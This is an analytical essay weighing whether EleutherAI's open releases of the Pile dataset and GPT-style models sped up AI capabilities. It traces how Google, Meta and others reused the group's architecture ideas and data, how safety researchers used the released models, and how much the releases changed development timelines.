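# The critique that EleutherAI's GPT-3 replication spread AI capabilities and hype

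## What EleutherAI released, and the arguments for and against

EleutherAI is a research group that began in July 2020 as a chat server for volunteers who wanted to build an open copy of GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI had just announced. Over the next nineteen months its members published a large training dataset, the code for training big models, and several models that anyone could download. Some people who worry about catastrophic risk from AI thought this was a mistake because it spread the skill of building large models, drew attention to them and made it normal to give them away. They believed this was bringing dangerous AI closer before anyone knew how to control it. EleutherAI's leading members also worried about catastrophic risk, but they gave safety as a main reason for releasing the models.

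GPT-3 is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text. Training adjusts the 175 billion numbers, called weights or parameters, that determine its behaviour. In 2020 it was among the most sophisticated models of its kind. It could draw primitive analogies, imitate Chaucer and complete simple code, according to VentureBeat's *Meet the people trying to replicate and open-source OpenAI's GPT-3*. OpenAI had eventually published GPT-3's predecessor, GPT-2, but kept GPT-3's weights and training data private, sold access through an online interface (API), and gave Microsoft an exclusive licence.

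Both sides of the argument depend on the difference between using a model through an API and having its weights. An API user sends text to the company's computers and gets text back, which is enough to study how the model behaves. Someone who has the weights can run the model on their own machines, look at what happens inside it at each step, change it, and train it further, and the company cannot later take away their ability to do so.

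### The releases

Connor Leahy, Sid Black and Leo Gao founded EleutherAI, at first under the name LibreAI. In a jokey retrospective on its first year, EleutherAI (2021) admitted that "we didn't actually expect to get very far" and that the pandemic had left everyone with time on their hands. Stella Biderman, who later led the group, told a US Senate forum that the founders thought technologies like GPT-3 were the future of AI and believed OpenAI's decision to withhold the model stifled innovation and research into its capabilities, limitations and biases.

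| Date | Release | Size | Share of GPT-3's parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 January 2021 | The Pile, a training dataset drawn from 22 sources | over 825 GiB of text | n/a |
| 21 March 2021 | GPT-Neo, two models | 1.3 and 2.7 billion parameters | 1.5% for the larger |
| June 2021 | GPT-J-6B | 6 billion parameters | 3.4% |
| 9 February 2022 | GPT-NeoX-20B | 20 billion parameters | 11% |

"Replication" is a loose word for what EleutherAI did, because it never trained a model with 175 billion parameters, GPT-3's full size. GPT-J-6B performed about as well as OpenAI's own 6.7-billion-parameter version of GPT-3, but no EleutherAI model consistently matched the largest version. By mid-2021 EleutherAI had code that could scale to 175 billion parameters, but it couldn't get the hardware because of a global chip shortage. It settled for a 20-billion-parameter model, which took 1,830 hours to train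 on 96 graphics processors. By the end of 2022 other developers had released models up to GPT-3's full size. EleutherAI wrote in a history of its second year that others had taken over, and it turned to studying models instead of racing to supply them.

According to *EleutherAI* (Phang, Bradley and colleagues, 2022), a paper by members of the group about how it worked, each of these models was still the largest public English model of its type when it was released, not counting an 11-billion-parameter model that performed badly.

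### The case against

The critique is scattered through posts and comments rather than set out in one careful paper. Many of these are on LessWrong, a discussion site with a long history of debate about AI risk. A post there titled *EleutherAI's GPT-NeoX-20B release* announced the group's biggest model and pointed readers to the safety argument in the accompanying paper, but hardly anyone took up the debate. According to one member's later account, the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes grants for work on existential risk, declined to support EleutherAI because the project looked mostly like capabilities research, meaning work that makes AI more powerful rather than safer.

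The critics share a concern about time. *How harmful are improvements in AI*, a 2022 LessWrong post by Hobbhahn and Räuker, loosely defined AI acceleration as anything that speeds up AI development and so shortens the wait for transformative AI. If alignment research (the work of making AI systems pursue what their developers or users intend) needs a certain number of years, acceleration takes some of them away. The argument is about what the release of GPT-J-6B leads other people to do, so it doesn't require the model itself to be dangerous, and hardly anybody thought it was. The argument has three versions, which should be considered separately because the evidence for each is different.

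One version of the critique is that EleutherAI spread know-how. The GPT-3 paper described the model's design, but building such a model also takes cleaned text, software that splits the training across many processors, and settings that keep a long run from going wrong. EleutherAI published all of these and worked in the open. Phang and colleagues described a server where almost all discussion was public and searchable, and where people with little computer science and no research experience sometimes became core contributors within weeks. They conceded that the group could weigh the harms of its major releases but could not give the same scrutiny to everything members discussed. Members could also take their skills elsewhere. Ben Wang, who built GPT-J-6B's training code with others, went on to do language model research at OpenAI. On this argument, spreading know-how increases risk because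 more teams become able to train large models, competition speeds everyone up, and alignment research has less time.

The claim about hype would hold even if nobody ever ran EleutherAI's code. Hype here means attention to a result together with the belief that it is worth copying. A group of hobbyists building its own GPT-3 makes a good news story, and people who read it learn that making these models bigger works and that you don't need to be OpenAI to do it. If the story draws in researchers and investors who would otherwise have turned to large models later or not at all, progress speeds up. EleutherAI's own retrospective gives this argument some support. It opens by joking that when GPT-3 appeared in 2020, "the entire ML world" was unimpressed, apart from a small band holding out against the "scaling-deniers". If that is even half true, many people had yet to be persuaded that scaling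 works.

Critics also worried that EleutherAI strengthened the norm of open release. *Artefacts of Intelligence*, Toby Shevlane's doctoral thesis on how AI researchers share their work, calls open sharing "routine and expected" in the field. It also covers attempts to depart from that norm, chiefly OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2, in which the company gradually put out more capable versions. Critics saw such experiments as the start of a useful habit. In their view, EleutherAI made withholding a model look pointless by building copies and giving them away, and a habit of open release might still persist when somebody trains a model that really is dangerous. But if openness was already the default, as Shevlane's description suggests, EleutherAI was restoring a norm more than creating one.

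Another objection concerns the project's momentum. In a 2022 LessWrong thread, someone defending EleutherAI's record asked what choice its leaders had once the project was more or less "on the rails", and whether they were supposed to delete the server or tell people who had worked hard for months that the group would not publish after all. A commenter, Ofer, replied in one sentence that the passage captured an important general class of dynamics that can contribute to man-made existential risks. The reply was a good one, because the momentum that the defender offered as an excuse is exactly what a critic would fear.

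The group's history gives some support to Ofer's point. Before EleutherAI existed, Leahy spent a couple of weeks on a copy of GPT-2, and people at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI-risk organisation, talked him out of releasing it because it would set a bad precedent. He could change his mind because it was one person's side project. In February 2022 EleutherAI had many followers, donated hardware and a public promise to release the weights in a week, and by its own account it was "stuck with" the date whether it was ready or not. Members spent that week finishing the paper that explained, among much else, why the release was safe. They had outlined that case long before, so this doesn't show that anybody suppressed a doubt, but it does suggest that members would have found it hard to give weight to a doubt that arose that week.

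### The defence

EleutherAI had published its reasons by July 2021, in a post called *Why Release A Large Language Model?*. In the post's best-known line, EleutherAI wrote that over 99% of the damage of GPT-3's release was done the moment the paper came out. The paper had shown how simple it was to build such a model, so any well-funded organisation could then do the same by spending more money. EleutherAI cited an OpenAI estimate that OpenAI's lead over replications was about six months at best.

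The post uses a second 99% figure in a separate argument. EleutherAI expected the top 1% of dangerous actors to cause more than 99% of the damage from such technologies, and thought those actors would get the technology anyway. On this view, keeping it from everyone else would prevent almost no harm and block a lot of useful research.

Neither figure comes with a calculation, and both are best read as meaning "nearly all". The post's evidence is a list of six other large models, and it is weaker than it looks. Two of them, Megatron-LM and Turing-NLG, came out before the GPT-3 paper and were at most a tenth of GPT-3's size. They show that big companies were already scaling up, which helps EleutherAI's case, but not that the GPT-3 paper set off a wave of copying. The post also argued that if "random volunteers on the internet" with donated computing could build such a model, then just about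 anyone could. At that point the volunteers had built a 6-billion-parameter model at most, and they never built one the size of GPT-3.

Elsewhere in the post, EleutherAI turned to propaganda and disinformation, comparing language models to Photoshop and saying that society would have to learn to cope with them. It saw many of the hallmarks of "security theatre" in companies that kept models behind a paid API and counted this as a contribution to safety. That may be a fair answer to people who worried about fake news, but it does not address the worry about acceleration. If anything, it strengthens the claim about norms, because EleutherAI was openly arguing that restricted access was a sham.

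EleutherAI gave a fuller answer on acceleration when it released the last model. *GPT-NeoX-20B* (Black, Biderman and colleagues, 2022) gave research access as the motive for the release, particularly for work on AI safety and the inner workings of models. The February 2022 version included a section on the effect on capabilities research. Black and colleagues granted that the release might speed up such research and add to the time pressure on alignment. But they argued that nobody could halt capabilities research altogether, so researchers should do work that advances alignment more than capabilities. They thought the release met that standard for two reasons. The model was well behind the state of the art, so the organisations pushing hardest on capabilities had little to learn from it. And the most valuable knowledge was that scaling worked at all, while the implementation was "very fungible",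 as the number of groups that had built their own models showed.

The test is incomplete as stated. If a release brings dangerous AI forward by a month, the whole field loses a month of alignment work. The release is worthwhile only if the extra alignment research it makes possible is worth more than that. Even a small acceleration can outweigh a fair amount of good research, especially if the field is growing and later months are worth more than earlier ones. The case for release therefore depends heavily on the acceleration being close to zero.

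The model did trail on most measures. Companies had already trained models with more than 500 billion parameters, about twenty-five times as many as GPT-NeoX-20B. In the results that EleutherAI (2022) published with the announcement, GPT-NeoX-20B averaged 49.3% on standard language tasks, against 54.0% for the largest GPT-3 model. On a multiple-choice test of factual knowledge where guessing earns 25%, it scored 29.0% against 33.4%. (The group later found a bug that had lowered some of its early scores, so the true gap may have been smaller.) One exception in the preprint is that GPT-J-6B matched the full GPT-3 on a set of competition mathematics problems, at about a thirtieth of the size. Black and colleagues took this as a strong sign that training on the Pile improves mathematical performance, and a laboratory with far larger models can still learn something from that.

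"Very fungible" is harder to accept, because a few pages earlier the same preprint calls many aspects of training large models "effectively a folk art" that only staff at a few private companies can learn. Both statements can be true, but only of different people. The implementation was fungible for Google or DeepMind, whose engineers already knew the art, but not for a university group or a start-up, and EleutherAI published a good part of what those groups lacked. The defence is therefore strong against the charge that EleutherAI sped up the leaders, but much weaker against the charge that it increased the number of teams that could follow them.

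Critics of acceleration also reject the general argument that others will soon do the same work anyway. *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve*, which doesn't name EleutherAI, starts from the premise that unaligned AI has more than a 10% chance of leading to catastrophe. On that premise, the essay calls speeding up public progress towards it "obviously bad" and says that anyone who wants to do so needs far better evidence than people usually offer. It finds the argument that others will do the work anyway inadequate. This seems right as a warning, since every developer in a race can make that argument and most of them do. But how much sooner something happens because of a given release is a factual question, and sometimes the release makes almost no difference.

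EleutherAI did set itself a limit. It said it would not release a "truly unprecedentedly large model", such as one with a quadrillion parameters (more than 5,000 times the size of GPT-3), because no one could know what such a system might do. It reasoned that models of GPT-3's scale were not dangerous in that way, because GPT-3 already existed and had not taken over the world. Black and colleagues added that their case for GPT-NeoX-20B "hinges crucially on the particular circumstances of this release", and urged anyone else thinking of releasing a powerful model to consider carefully what to release, how and when. Critics who took EleutherAI to favour publishing everything were therefore wrong. But the limit only rules out being the first to release a model of unprecedented size, so it rises whenever someone else goes first with a bigger one.

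### Who gains from access

Black and colleagues argued that the releases would help alignment research, much of which can't be done through an API. Interpretability research, which tries to work out how a model arrives at its answers, requires examining and altering the weights and the activity inside the network. Many approaches to controlling a model require training it further. Size also matters because some abilities appear only in larger models. Some alignment researchers had asked Leahy why GPT-2, which was already public, wasn't enough. The answer in the preprint was that you can't learn much about transformative AI from models that "can barely form coherent sentences".

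The most direct challenge to this came in the comments on Hobbhahn and Räuker's post. Someone from EleutherAI had said that the group's models were far behind the frontier and so added very little to progress, and that there was a significant chance that any alignment research worth having would need access to large language models. A commenter agreed in reply that the models helped safety research, but wrote, "If an aligned researcher can benefit from access, so could a non-aligned researcher". The commenter called the result "accidental acceleration" and asked up to what point people should keep opening closed models for the sake of alignment.

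The reply is correct, and EleutherAI could not answer it by pointing to more good uses, because anyone can download the model for any purpose. The defence needs a reason to think the release helps good uses more than bad ones, and there are two places to look for one.

One asymmetry is in who accelerates AI progress. If a handful of leading laboratories drive nearly all of it, and they gain little from a model worse than their own, then it doesn't matter much that thousands of other people download that model. A student who trains GPT-J-6B to write limericks is a "non-aligned researcher" in the commenter's sense but doesn't bring dangerous AI any closer. This is why EleutherAI repeatedly emphasized how far it was behind the leading laboratories. The asymmetry no longer holds if outsiders later become leaders, or if the laboratories learn techniques from them.

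Open weights help everyone who lacked access, and few of those people work on safety. Hobbhahn and Räuker found 533 papers on AI safety in 2021, against 35,000 to 47,000 on AI and machine learning in general, using a keyword search that they admitted was crude. If the benefits of open weights were spread evenly, they would go to roughly 65 to 90 other papers for every one on safety. Given that ratio, the defence works only if alignment researchers were unusually short of access, so that each gained far more than the average user. Black and colleagues gave some support for this, pointing out that only large organisations had the latest models and that these organisations employed far fewer people on alignment than on capabilities. But alignment researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic already had better models, and demand from outsiders was sometimes lower than one might expect. EleutherAI offered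 partly trained versions of GPT-NeoX-20B, saved at intervals during training, so that people could study how a model learns, but by the time it wrote its second-year history it had received "zero serious requests" for them.

A third asymmetry may be that releasing weights helps safety research more than capabilities research. *Sometimes people say releasing model weights is bad*, another post from the same circles, argues that checking a model's properties requires the model itself, while building a better one mostly requires knowing how to train it. The main exception, according to the post, is if existing models are already close to general intelligence and lack only the right software around them, because open weights would then let many more people look for that software. This exception was unlikely to apply in 2022 to a 20-billion-parameter model that scored close to chance on a knowledge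 test. But EleutherAI also released the Pile and its training code, which are what someone trying to train a better model would want.

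## What later models and safety papers took from EleutherAI

Some of the largest AI developers later used the Pile, and two design choices from EleutherAI's models reappeared in models built by Google and Meta. The evidence comes from the technical papers that developers publish with their models, which usually credit the source of each dataset and design change. A credit is good evidence that a team used something, but it doesn't show that the team would have been slowed without it, because engineers who use an existing component rarely record how long it would have taken to build another. Credits can also understate influence, since nobody has to cite what they learned from reading someone else's code or chat server.

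### The parallel block in PaLM

PaLM, a 540-billion-parameter model that Google announced in April 2022, used an idea from EleutherAI's GPT-J-6B, a model ninety times smaller. PaLM was then among the most capable models in the world. Its use of the idea counts against EleutherAI's argument, made two months earlier, that the leading organisations had little to learn from a model as far behind as GPT-NeoX-20B.

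Like GPT-3, PaLM is a transformer, a network built from a tall stack of near-identical blocks. Each block does two jobs. Attention lets the representation of each word draw on the words before it, and a feed-forward network (MLP) processes each word's representation separately. In the usual serial arrangement, the MLP has to wait for attention to finish:

$$y = x + \text{MLP}(\text{LN}(x + \text{Attn}(\text{LN}(x))))$$

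Here x is what enters the block, y is what leaves it, and LN is a normalisation step that keeps the numbers in a stable range. (This is the PaLM paper's shorthand. In practice the output of attention also goes straight into the final sum.) Ben Wang and Aran Komatsuzaki, who made GPT-J-6B, instead fed the same normalised input to both parts and added up the results:

$$y = x + \text{MLP}(\text{LN}(x)) + \text{Attn}(\text{LN}(x))$$

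The parallel form is faster mainly because the chips spend less time waiting for each other. A large model doesn't fit on one chip, so engineers split its matrices across many, and each chip computes only part of every sum. The chips then swap and total their partial results, which is called an all-reduce. The serial form needs one all-reduce after attention and another after the MLP. In the parallel form, each chip adds its own two partial results first, so one all-reduce is enough. In the Google paper *Efficiently Scaling Transformer Inference*, Pope, Douglas and colleagues (2022) credited the design to Wang and Komatsuzaki and explained that it halves this part of the communication time. It also lets engineers merge several matrix multiplications into larger ones, which the chips handle more efficiently.

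Google's PaLM paper (Chowdhery and colleagues, 2022) reported that the parallel form made training roughly 15% faster at large scale, a figure that *Simplifying Transformer Blocks* (2023) repeats. At that rate, a 100-day run would take about 87 days. In ablations, which change one component and keep the rest fixed, the parallel form slightly reduced quality at 8 billion parameters but not at 62 billion. The team extrapolated that it would do no harm at 540 billion. Black and colleagues at EleutherAI also reported 15% higher throughput in GPT-J-6B's training code, with similar learning curves early in training.

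Parallel layers saved time after training too. When Pope and colleagues switched PaLM's layers back to the serial form, generating each word took 14% longer. They also found that PaLM used the hardware up to 10% more efficiently than a similarly sized model of the older design, mostly because of the parallel layers.

So a frontier laboratory did learn something useful from EleutherAI. Google may have found the idea especially easy to pick up, since Wang had written GPT-J-6B's training code in JAX, Google's own software library, and Google's TPU Research Cloud was one of the programs that donated computing to EleutherAI. But the idea wasn't wholly new. *Simplifying Transformer Blocks* traces it to a 2019 paper by Zhao and colleagues as well as to GPT-J-6B. Wang and Komatsuzaki added a working language model of respectable size that used it. Google was able to test the design at 62 billion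 parameters and could surely have tried it without them, though nobody knows whether or when it would have.

Google also used the parallel block in ViT-22B, a large image model. Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute adopted it for Falcon, a family of open models with up to 180 billion parameters. *The Falcon Series of Open Language Models* (2023) credits Wang and Komatsuzaki for the design.

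### Rotary embeddings and Books3 in LLaMA

Meta's LLaMA models, released in February 2023, had between 7 and 65 billion parameters. For each change to the original transformer, *LLaMA* (Touvron, Lavril and colleagues, 2023) names the model that inspired it. It lists "GPTNeo" for rotary position embeddings and credits Su and colleagues with inventing them.

Attention by itself does not account for how far apart two words are, so designers add information about position. Attention calculates how much one word matters to another by multiplying two lists of numbers, a query and a key. Rotary embeddings group the numbers in each list into pairs, treat each pair as an arrow on a flat surface, and rotate the arrow by an angle that depends on the word's position. If each step adds an angle θ, the third word's arrow turns by 3θ and the tenth word's by 10θ. The result of the multiplication depends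 on the angle between the arrows, which the rotation changes by 7θ, just as it would for words 103 and 110. The effect of position on the result therefore depends on the distance between the two words, not on their absolute places in the text.

If each pair is written as a complex number, a query q at position m becomes $qe^{im\theta}$ and a key k at position n becomes $ke^{in\theta}$. Their dot product then depends on position only through the difference m − n. Pairs rotate at different speeds, so some respond to small gaps and others to long ones.

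Jianlin Su developed rotary embeddings in a series of Chinese-language blog posts and a 2021 preprint. EleutherAI's *Rotary Embeddings*, a post from the same year, noted that the method was already popular in some Chinese research circles and aimed to make it more widely known. It included a derivation, working code and experiments. Models of about 1.4 billion parameters learned around 30% faster with rotary embeddings than with the learned positions that GPT-3 used, and the extra computation slowed training by only 1–3%. EleutherAI had also added the method to its GPT-Neo code, which may be where Meta's label comes from. The GPT-Neo models it had already released used the older method, and GPT-J-6B was its first main model with rotary embeddings.

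EleutherAI's contribution to rotary embeddings was publicity backed by tests, which fits the critics' idea of hype fairly well. Biderman joked about it at the time in a tweet, cited by Phang and colleagues, that begins "Gee Stella, #EleutherAI sure hypes rotary embeddings a lot." The tests were useful evidence, but they didn't settle which method was best. *What Language Model to Train if You Have One Million GPU Hours?* (Le Scao, Wang and colleagues, 2022) reports a comparison by the team behind BLOOM, a large open model from 2022, in which rotary embeddings did slightly worse than GPT-3's method. ALiBi, a newer method that weakens attention between words as they get further apart, did better than both.

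| Position method | EleutherAI's test: prediction error (lower is better) | BLOOM team's test: average task accuracy (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Learned positions, as in GPT-3 | 2.240 | 41.71% |
| Relative positions, as in Google's T5 | 2.223 | not tested |
| Rotary | 2.173 | 41.46% |
| ALiBi | not tested | 43.70% |
| No position signal | not tested | 41.23% |

The two tests used different data and measured different things, so they don't directly contradict each other. But the accuracy figures, apart from ALiBi's, are close enough to make it doubtful that LLaMA's success depended on choosing rotary embeddings. Meta could also have learned of the method from Su's public preprint or from PaLM, which used rotary embeddings and from which Touvron and colleagues took a different component.

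LLaMA's training data also included Books3, the Pile's large collection of books, along with public-domain books from Project Gutenberg. Books made up 4.5% of what the models saw in training, or about 63 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) for the larger models. Training went through the books about twice. Touvron and colleagues suggested that LLaMA lagged on a test of academic knowledge because it had trained on only 177 gigabytes of books and papers, while some rival models had trained on up to two terabytes of books.

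Most of LLaMA came from sources other than EleutherAI. Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, supplied 67% of the data, and C4, Google's cleaned-up version of the same archive, supplied another 15%. The training plan drew on DeepMind's Chinchilla study, which had found that developers were building models too large for the amount of text they used. The Chinchilla results recommended about 200 billion tokens for a 10-billion-parameter model, but Touvron and colleagues trained their smallest model on a trillion tokens and found that it was still improving. EleutherAI had no part in this finding. Training on more text, more than any component, is why a 13-billion-parameter LLaMA could beat GPT-3 on most tests.

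The Pile may also have had some influence that wasn't cited. LLaMA's remaining data came from GitHub, Wikipedia, arXiv and Stack Exchange, all of which are also in the Pile. Meta processed these sources itself and didn't credit the Pile for the selection. It could have copied the selection or arrived at it independently, since Wikipedia is an obvious choice for anyone who needs large amounts of good text.

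### Who else trained on the Pile

OPT was Meta's earlier attempt to match GPT-3, at the full 175 billion parameters. In *OPT*, Zhang, Roller and colleagues (2022) combined part of the Pile with Reddit conversations and the data used to train an older Meta model. They kept eight of the Pile's 22 sources, including its web pages, patents, film subtitles and Wikipedia, and dropped sources that made trial runs less stable or seemed otherwise unsuitable. They also found the Pile "particularly full of duplicate documents" and advised future users to clean it again. Meta evidently still thought using the Pile was less trouble than building a dataset from scratch. The next section discusses an estimate of how much time it saved.

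AI21 Labs, an Israeli company, trained Jurassic-1 on the Pile. The model was slightly larger than GPT-3 and came out in August 2021, eight months after the dataset. Black and colleagues learned privately from Jurassic-1's developers that it was trained on the Pile, and recorded this in a footnote. Microsoft and NVIDIA used parts of the Pile to train Megatron-Turing NLG, their 530-billion-parameter model of 2021. Later users included Salesforce and Apple, which trained its OpenELM models on the Pile, according to TechRadar's *Investigation finds companies are training AI models with YouTube content without permission*.

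Anthropic also used EleutherAI's work, and its case shows how hard it can be to sort these uses into good and bad. Its 2021 paper *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, by Askell and colleagues, drew most of the smaller sources in its training mix from the Pile. Both critics and defenders of EleutherAI could cite the paper, because it was alignment research and its models were an early step towards Claude, Anthropic's commercial product.

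This is a long list for a dataset that volunteers assembled in a few months, and it supports the claim that EleutherAI spread the means of training large models. It is less clear how much the Pile improved those models. Before training BLOOM, Le Scao and colleagues trained the same 1.3-billion-parameter model on three datasets and compared average scores on 27 tasks. The model scored 42.79% with the Pile, 42.77% with C4, and 41.72% with a web collection called OSCAR. They concluded that mixing web pages with curated sources helps, but the 0.02-point gap between the Pile and C4 is negligible. C4 was already public, so a team without the Pile could have used it and scored about the same on this test.

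Falcon's developers were more critical of the Pile. They modelled their curated data on it but left out parts with serious quality or licensing problems, and rebuilt the rest from scratch to ensure high quality and make it fit their own data-processing software. They also found that adding books, conversations and technical text did not improve the models further once they had filtered their web pages well enough. *The Falcon Series of Open Language Models* says they still made such material 13% of the training data, hoping it would make the models useful for a wider range of tasks.

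### EleutherAI's part in BLOOM

EleutherAI contributed to BLOOM more through its people than its data. The BigScience workshop, a research collaboration that began around the company Hugging Face and French language researchers, built this 176-billion-parameter model on a French public supercomputer to cover 46 human languages. EleutherAI's website lists BLOOM among the efforts its members "seeded or contributed to". The contributor lists in *BLOOM* (Le Scao, Fan and colleagues, 2022) support at least the claim that they contributed. They include four co-authors of the GPT-NeoX-20B paper, Biderman, Gao, Jason Phang and Jonathan Tow, with Biderman and Tow among the major contributors. But the lists run to hundreds of names, and more than 1,200 people registered for the project.

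EleutherAI's clearest technical contribution was its Language Model Evaluation Harness, a program that runs many standard tests on different models in the same way. The BLOOM team, which included EleutherAI members, used it to choose between designs, including in the comparisons of datasets and position methods above. Those tests led the team to reject the technique that EleutherAI had promoted. Meta also followed the harness's method of scoring multiple-choice answers when it tested LLaMA. A standard test suite helps both model builders and safety researchers, largely because it shows which changes work.

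BigScience got its training data and main training software from sources other than EleutherAI. It assembled its own 1.6-terabyte multilingual collection because the Pile is mostly English and the project wanted closer control over where its text came from. It trained the model with software from NVIDIA and Microsoft, which EleutherAI had also used as the base for its own code. Le Scao and colleagues noted that EleutherAI had been the only non-corporate group outside China developing large language models before BigScience. So BigScience could plausibly have followed EleutherAI's example, but the project started when it won a grant of computing time, and a grant of that size could have produced a large model without that example.

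### Safety research on EleutherAI's models

Google and Meta took ideas, data and test software from EleutherAI. They had no use for the weights of GPT-J-6B, but safety researchers did.

The best-known case is ROME, a method for editing facts inside a model. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) looked for where a model stores a fact such as the Space Needle being in Seattle. They ran a prompt about the Space Needle and saved the network's internal state at every layer and word. Next they scrambled the numbers representing the name, so that the model no longer gave the right answer. They repeated the scrambled run many times, restoring a different saved state each time. The answer tended to return when they restored the middle layers at the last word of the name, and the MLPs there seemed to play a large part in recalling the fact. ROME edits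 a fact by calculating a small change to the weights of one such MLP, so that the model writes, for example, as though the Eiffel Tower were in Rome.

Every step of this work required the model's weights, because the researchers had to read the network's internal states, overwrite them partway through a run and then alter the model itself. Meng and colleagues did most of their tracing on the largest GPT-2, which OpenAI had published in 2019, so not all of the work depended on EleutherAI. They used GPT-J-6B to show that the editing also worked in a model four times the size. Their follow-up, *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, relied more heavily on EleutherAI's models, inserting thousands of facts at once into GPT-J-6B and GPT-NeoX-20B.

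Redwood Research, a safety laboratory, used GPT-Neo in a project on extreme reliability. Its researchers trained the model further on fan fiction to continue stories, then tried to build a filter that would almost never let through a continuation in which someone got hurt. GPT-Neo was a convenient way to generate the stories, but another decent text generator would probably have worked.

The tuned lens, a method that Belrose and colleagues at EleutherAI and elsewhere published in 2023, requires access to a model's internal states. For each layer, they trained a simple translator that turns the internal state into a guess at the next word. The guesses from the first layer to the last show how the prediction develops. They found that unusual patterns in these guesses could help detect prompts designed to hijack a model. They tested the method on models of up to 20 billion parameters, including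 EleutherAI's own.

This work might have happened without EleutherAI, as might the harms. By the end of 2021 Meta had released its FairSeq models, with up to 13 billion parameters, and in May 2022 it published most of the OPT family. A researcher who needed a mid-sized model whose internals they could study would have had one within about six months of GPT-J-6B's release. If EleutherAI's defenders discount the harm because others were about to release similar models, they have to discount this benefit too.

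EleutherAI's later Pythia models are harder to replace. They come in eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, and were built for studying how abilities and faults develop during training. EleutherAI trained them all on the Pile and released saved copies from throughout training, along with the exact order in which the models saw their data. Researchers can therefore check what a model had read before it learned something. Few developers of open models make this possible. According to *Pythia* (2023), the work took 544,280 GPU-hours, about three times what GPT-NeoX-20B had needed. The models did not compete with the state of the art, so Pythia comes much closer than the earlier releases to helping safety research without also helping capabilities research. It also came out in 2023, after EleutherAI had stopped trying to match GPT-3.

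Researchers still use EleutherAI's older models. *The Structure of Relation Decoding Linear Operators in Large Language Models* (2025) studies simple mathematical maps that can turn a model's representation of one thing, such as a country, into its representation of a related thing, such as the country's capital. Its experiments include GPT-J-6B, then four years old, alongside Meta's much newer Llama 3.1. GPT-J-6B had become a standard test model, and using it makes new results easier to compare with old ones.

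EleutherAI itself now works on making open release safer. For *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, several of them from EleutherAI, trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on data filtered to remove text relevant to biological weapons. They then tried to restore the knowledge by training the models on up to 300 million tokens of such text, but this largely failed. An experiment like this requires control of the whole training process, including the data, so researchers can't do it by downloading somebody else's finished weights.

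## Estimates of how much difference the releases made

Credits in technical papers show who used EleutherAI's work, but the critics' case depends on how much time it saved them. In 2022, Ben Cottier studied how models like GPT-3 spread and estimated delays and speed-ups in weeks and months. The same year, Michaël Trazzi, who had interviewed Leahy, scored EleutherAI's good and bad effects against the harm of publishing the GPT-3 paper. Both sets of numbers are mostly educated guesses, but they help show which assumptions matter most.

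### The gap in computation

EleutherAI's largest model had 11% of GPT-3's parameters, but a parameter count ignores how much text a model learned from. The number of arithmetic operations in training is a better measure of the effort. Engineers estimate it as

$$C \approx 6ND$$

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens. For each token, each parameter takes part in about two operations when the model makes its prediction (a multiplication and an addition), and about four more when the training software works out how to adjust the weights.

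GPT-3 was trained on 300 billion tokens, which took about 6 × 175 billion × 300 billion operations, or 3.15 × 10²³. The model card *GPT-J 6B* (Wang and Komatsuzaki, 2021) lists 6.05 billion parameters and 402 billion tokens. Black and colleagues trained GPT-NeoX-20B for 150,000 steps of about 3.15 million tokens each, or about 472 billion tokens in total. They also tested all three models on LAMBADA, where a model must predict the last word of a passage.

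| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Operations | Share of GPT-3's | LAMBADA accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 3.15 × 10²³ | 100% | 75.2% |
| GPT-J-6B | 6.05 billion | 402 billion | 1.46 × 10²² | 4.6% | 68.3% |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 20 billion | 472 billion | 5.67 × 10²² | 18% | 72.0% |

The hardware figures for GPT-NeoX-20B provide a rough check on the formula. Its 96 processors each ran at 117 trillion operations a second for 1,830 hours, for a total of 7.4 × 10²² operations. This is higher than the formula's estimate, probably because the team saved memory by calculating part of the network twice. Doing so raises the 6 in the formula to about 8 and the total to 7.6 × 10²², close to the hardware figure.

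The gap in accuracy is much smaller than the gap in computation, because each further improvement takes more computation than the last. Computation is still the better guide to how hard it would have been to match GPT-3. On the same 96 processors, a training run the size of GPT-3's would have taken about 14 months instead of 11 weeks. Sid Black, who did most of the work on GPT-NeoX-20B, told Cottier there was a 40–50% chance that the team had the skills to match GPT-3 and lacked only the hardware. Cottier thought this was overconfident, but estimated a more than 20% chance that the team would have succeeded by February 2022 if it had had enough hardware from the start.

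### Cottier's case studies

Cottier did the research on a fellowship at the think tank Rethink Priorities, which published it as *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*. The work took about 500 hours, mostly between April and August 2022. Cottier examined nine models in detail, including GPT-3, and built a database of when developers made each one, what it cost and what they published about it. The information came from public documents and from interviews or emails with about 30 people, about 17 of whom had worked on large language models.

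Cottier's term "GPT-3-like" covers models of the same general type whose training took at least 10²³ operations. *Background for understanding the diffusion of large language models*, an earlier post in the series, calls this a flawed proxy for ability because a developer can waste any amount of computation. By the formula above, training GPT-NeoX-20B took a little over half the threshold number of operations, and training GPT-J-6B took about 15%.

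Matching GPT-3 also became easier over time. Using DeepMind's Chinchilla results from March 2022, Cottier calculated that a developer could train a model to predict text as well as GPT-3 with a third of the computation, by using 15 billion parameters and nearly 1.2 trillion tokens. GPT-NeoX-20B was larger but was trained on only 40% as much text. Cottier thought a group like EleutherAI could probably replicate GPT-3 by late 2022 if it collected enough data.

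The first model to beat GPT-3 was Gopher, which DeepMind finished training in December 2020, seven months after the GPT-3 paper. That is close to the six-month lead that EleutherAI had cited from OpenAI. It is also good evidence that the leading developers didn't need EleutherAI, which released the Pile on 1 January 2021 and its models later. Outsiders had to wait until 23 months after the GPT-3 paper for the first successful copy they could download, Meta's OPT-175B. Even then, researchers had to apply for the weights, and the model scored about 2% worse than GPT-3 on average across 14 tests, which only just met Cottier's standard for "equally good".

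### Leaders and followers

Cottier's estimates suggest that EleutherAI made very little difference to the leading laboratories and a modest difference to some of the developers behind them.

| Cause | Developer affected | Estimated effect | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning of GPT-3 | Google and DeepMind | 6 months sooner | 1 to 18 months |
| Training code released long after the first such model | Leading developers | At most 1 month sooner (90% confident) | None given |
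| The Pile | Meta (OPT-175B) | Perhaps over a week sooner | None given |
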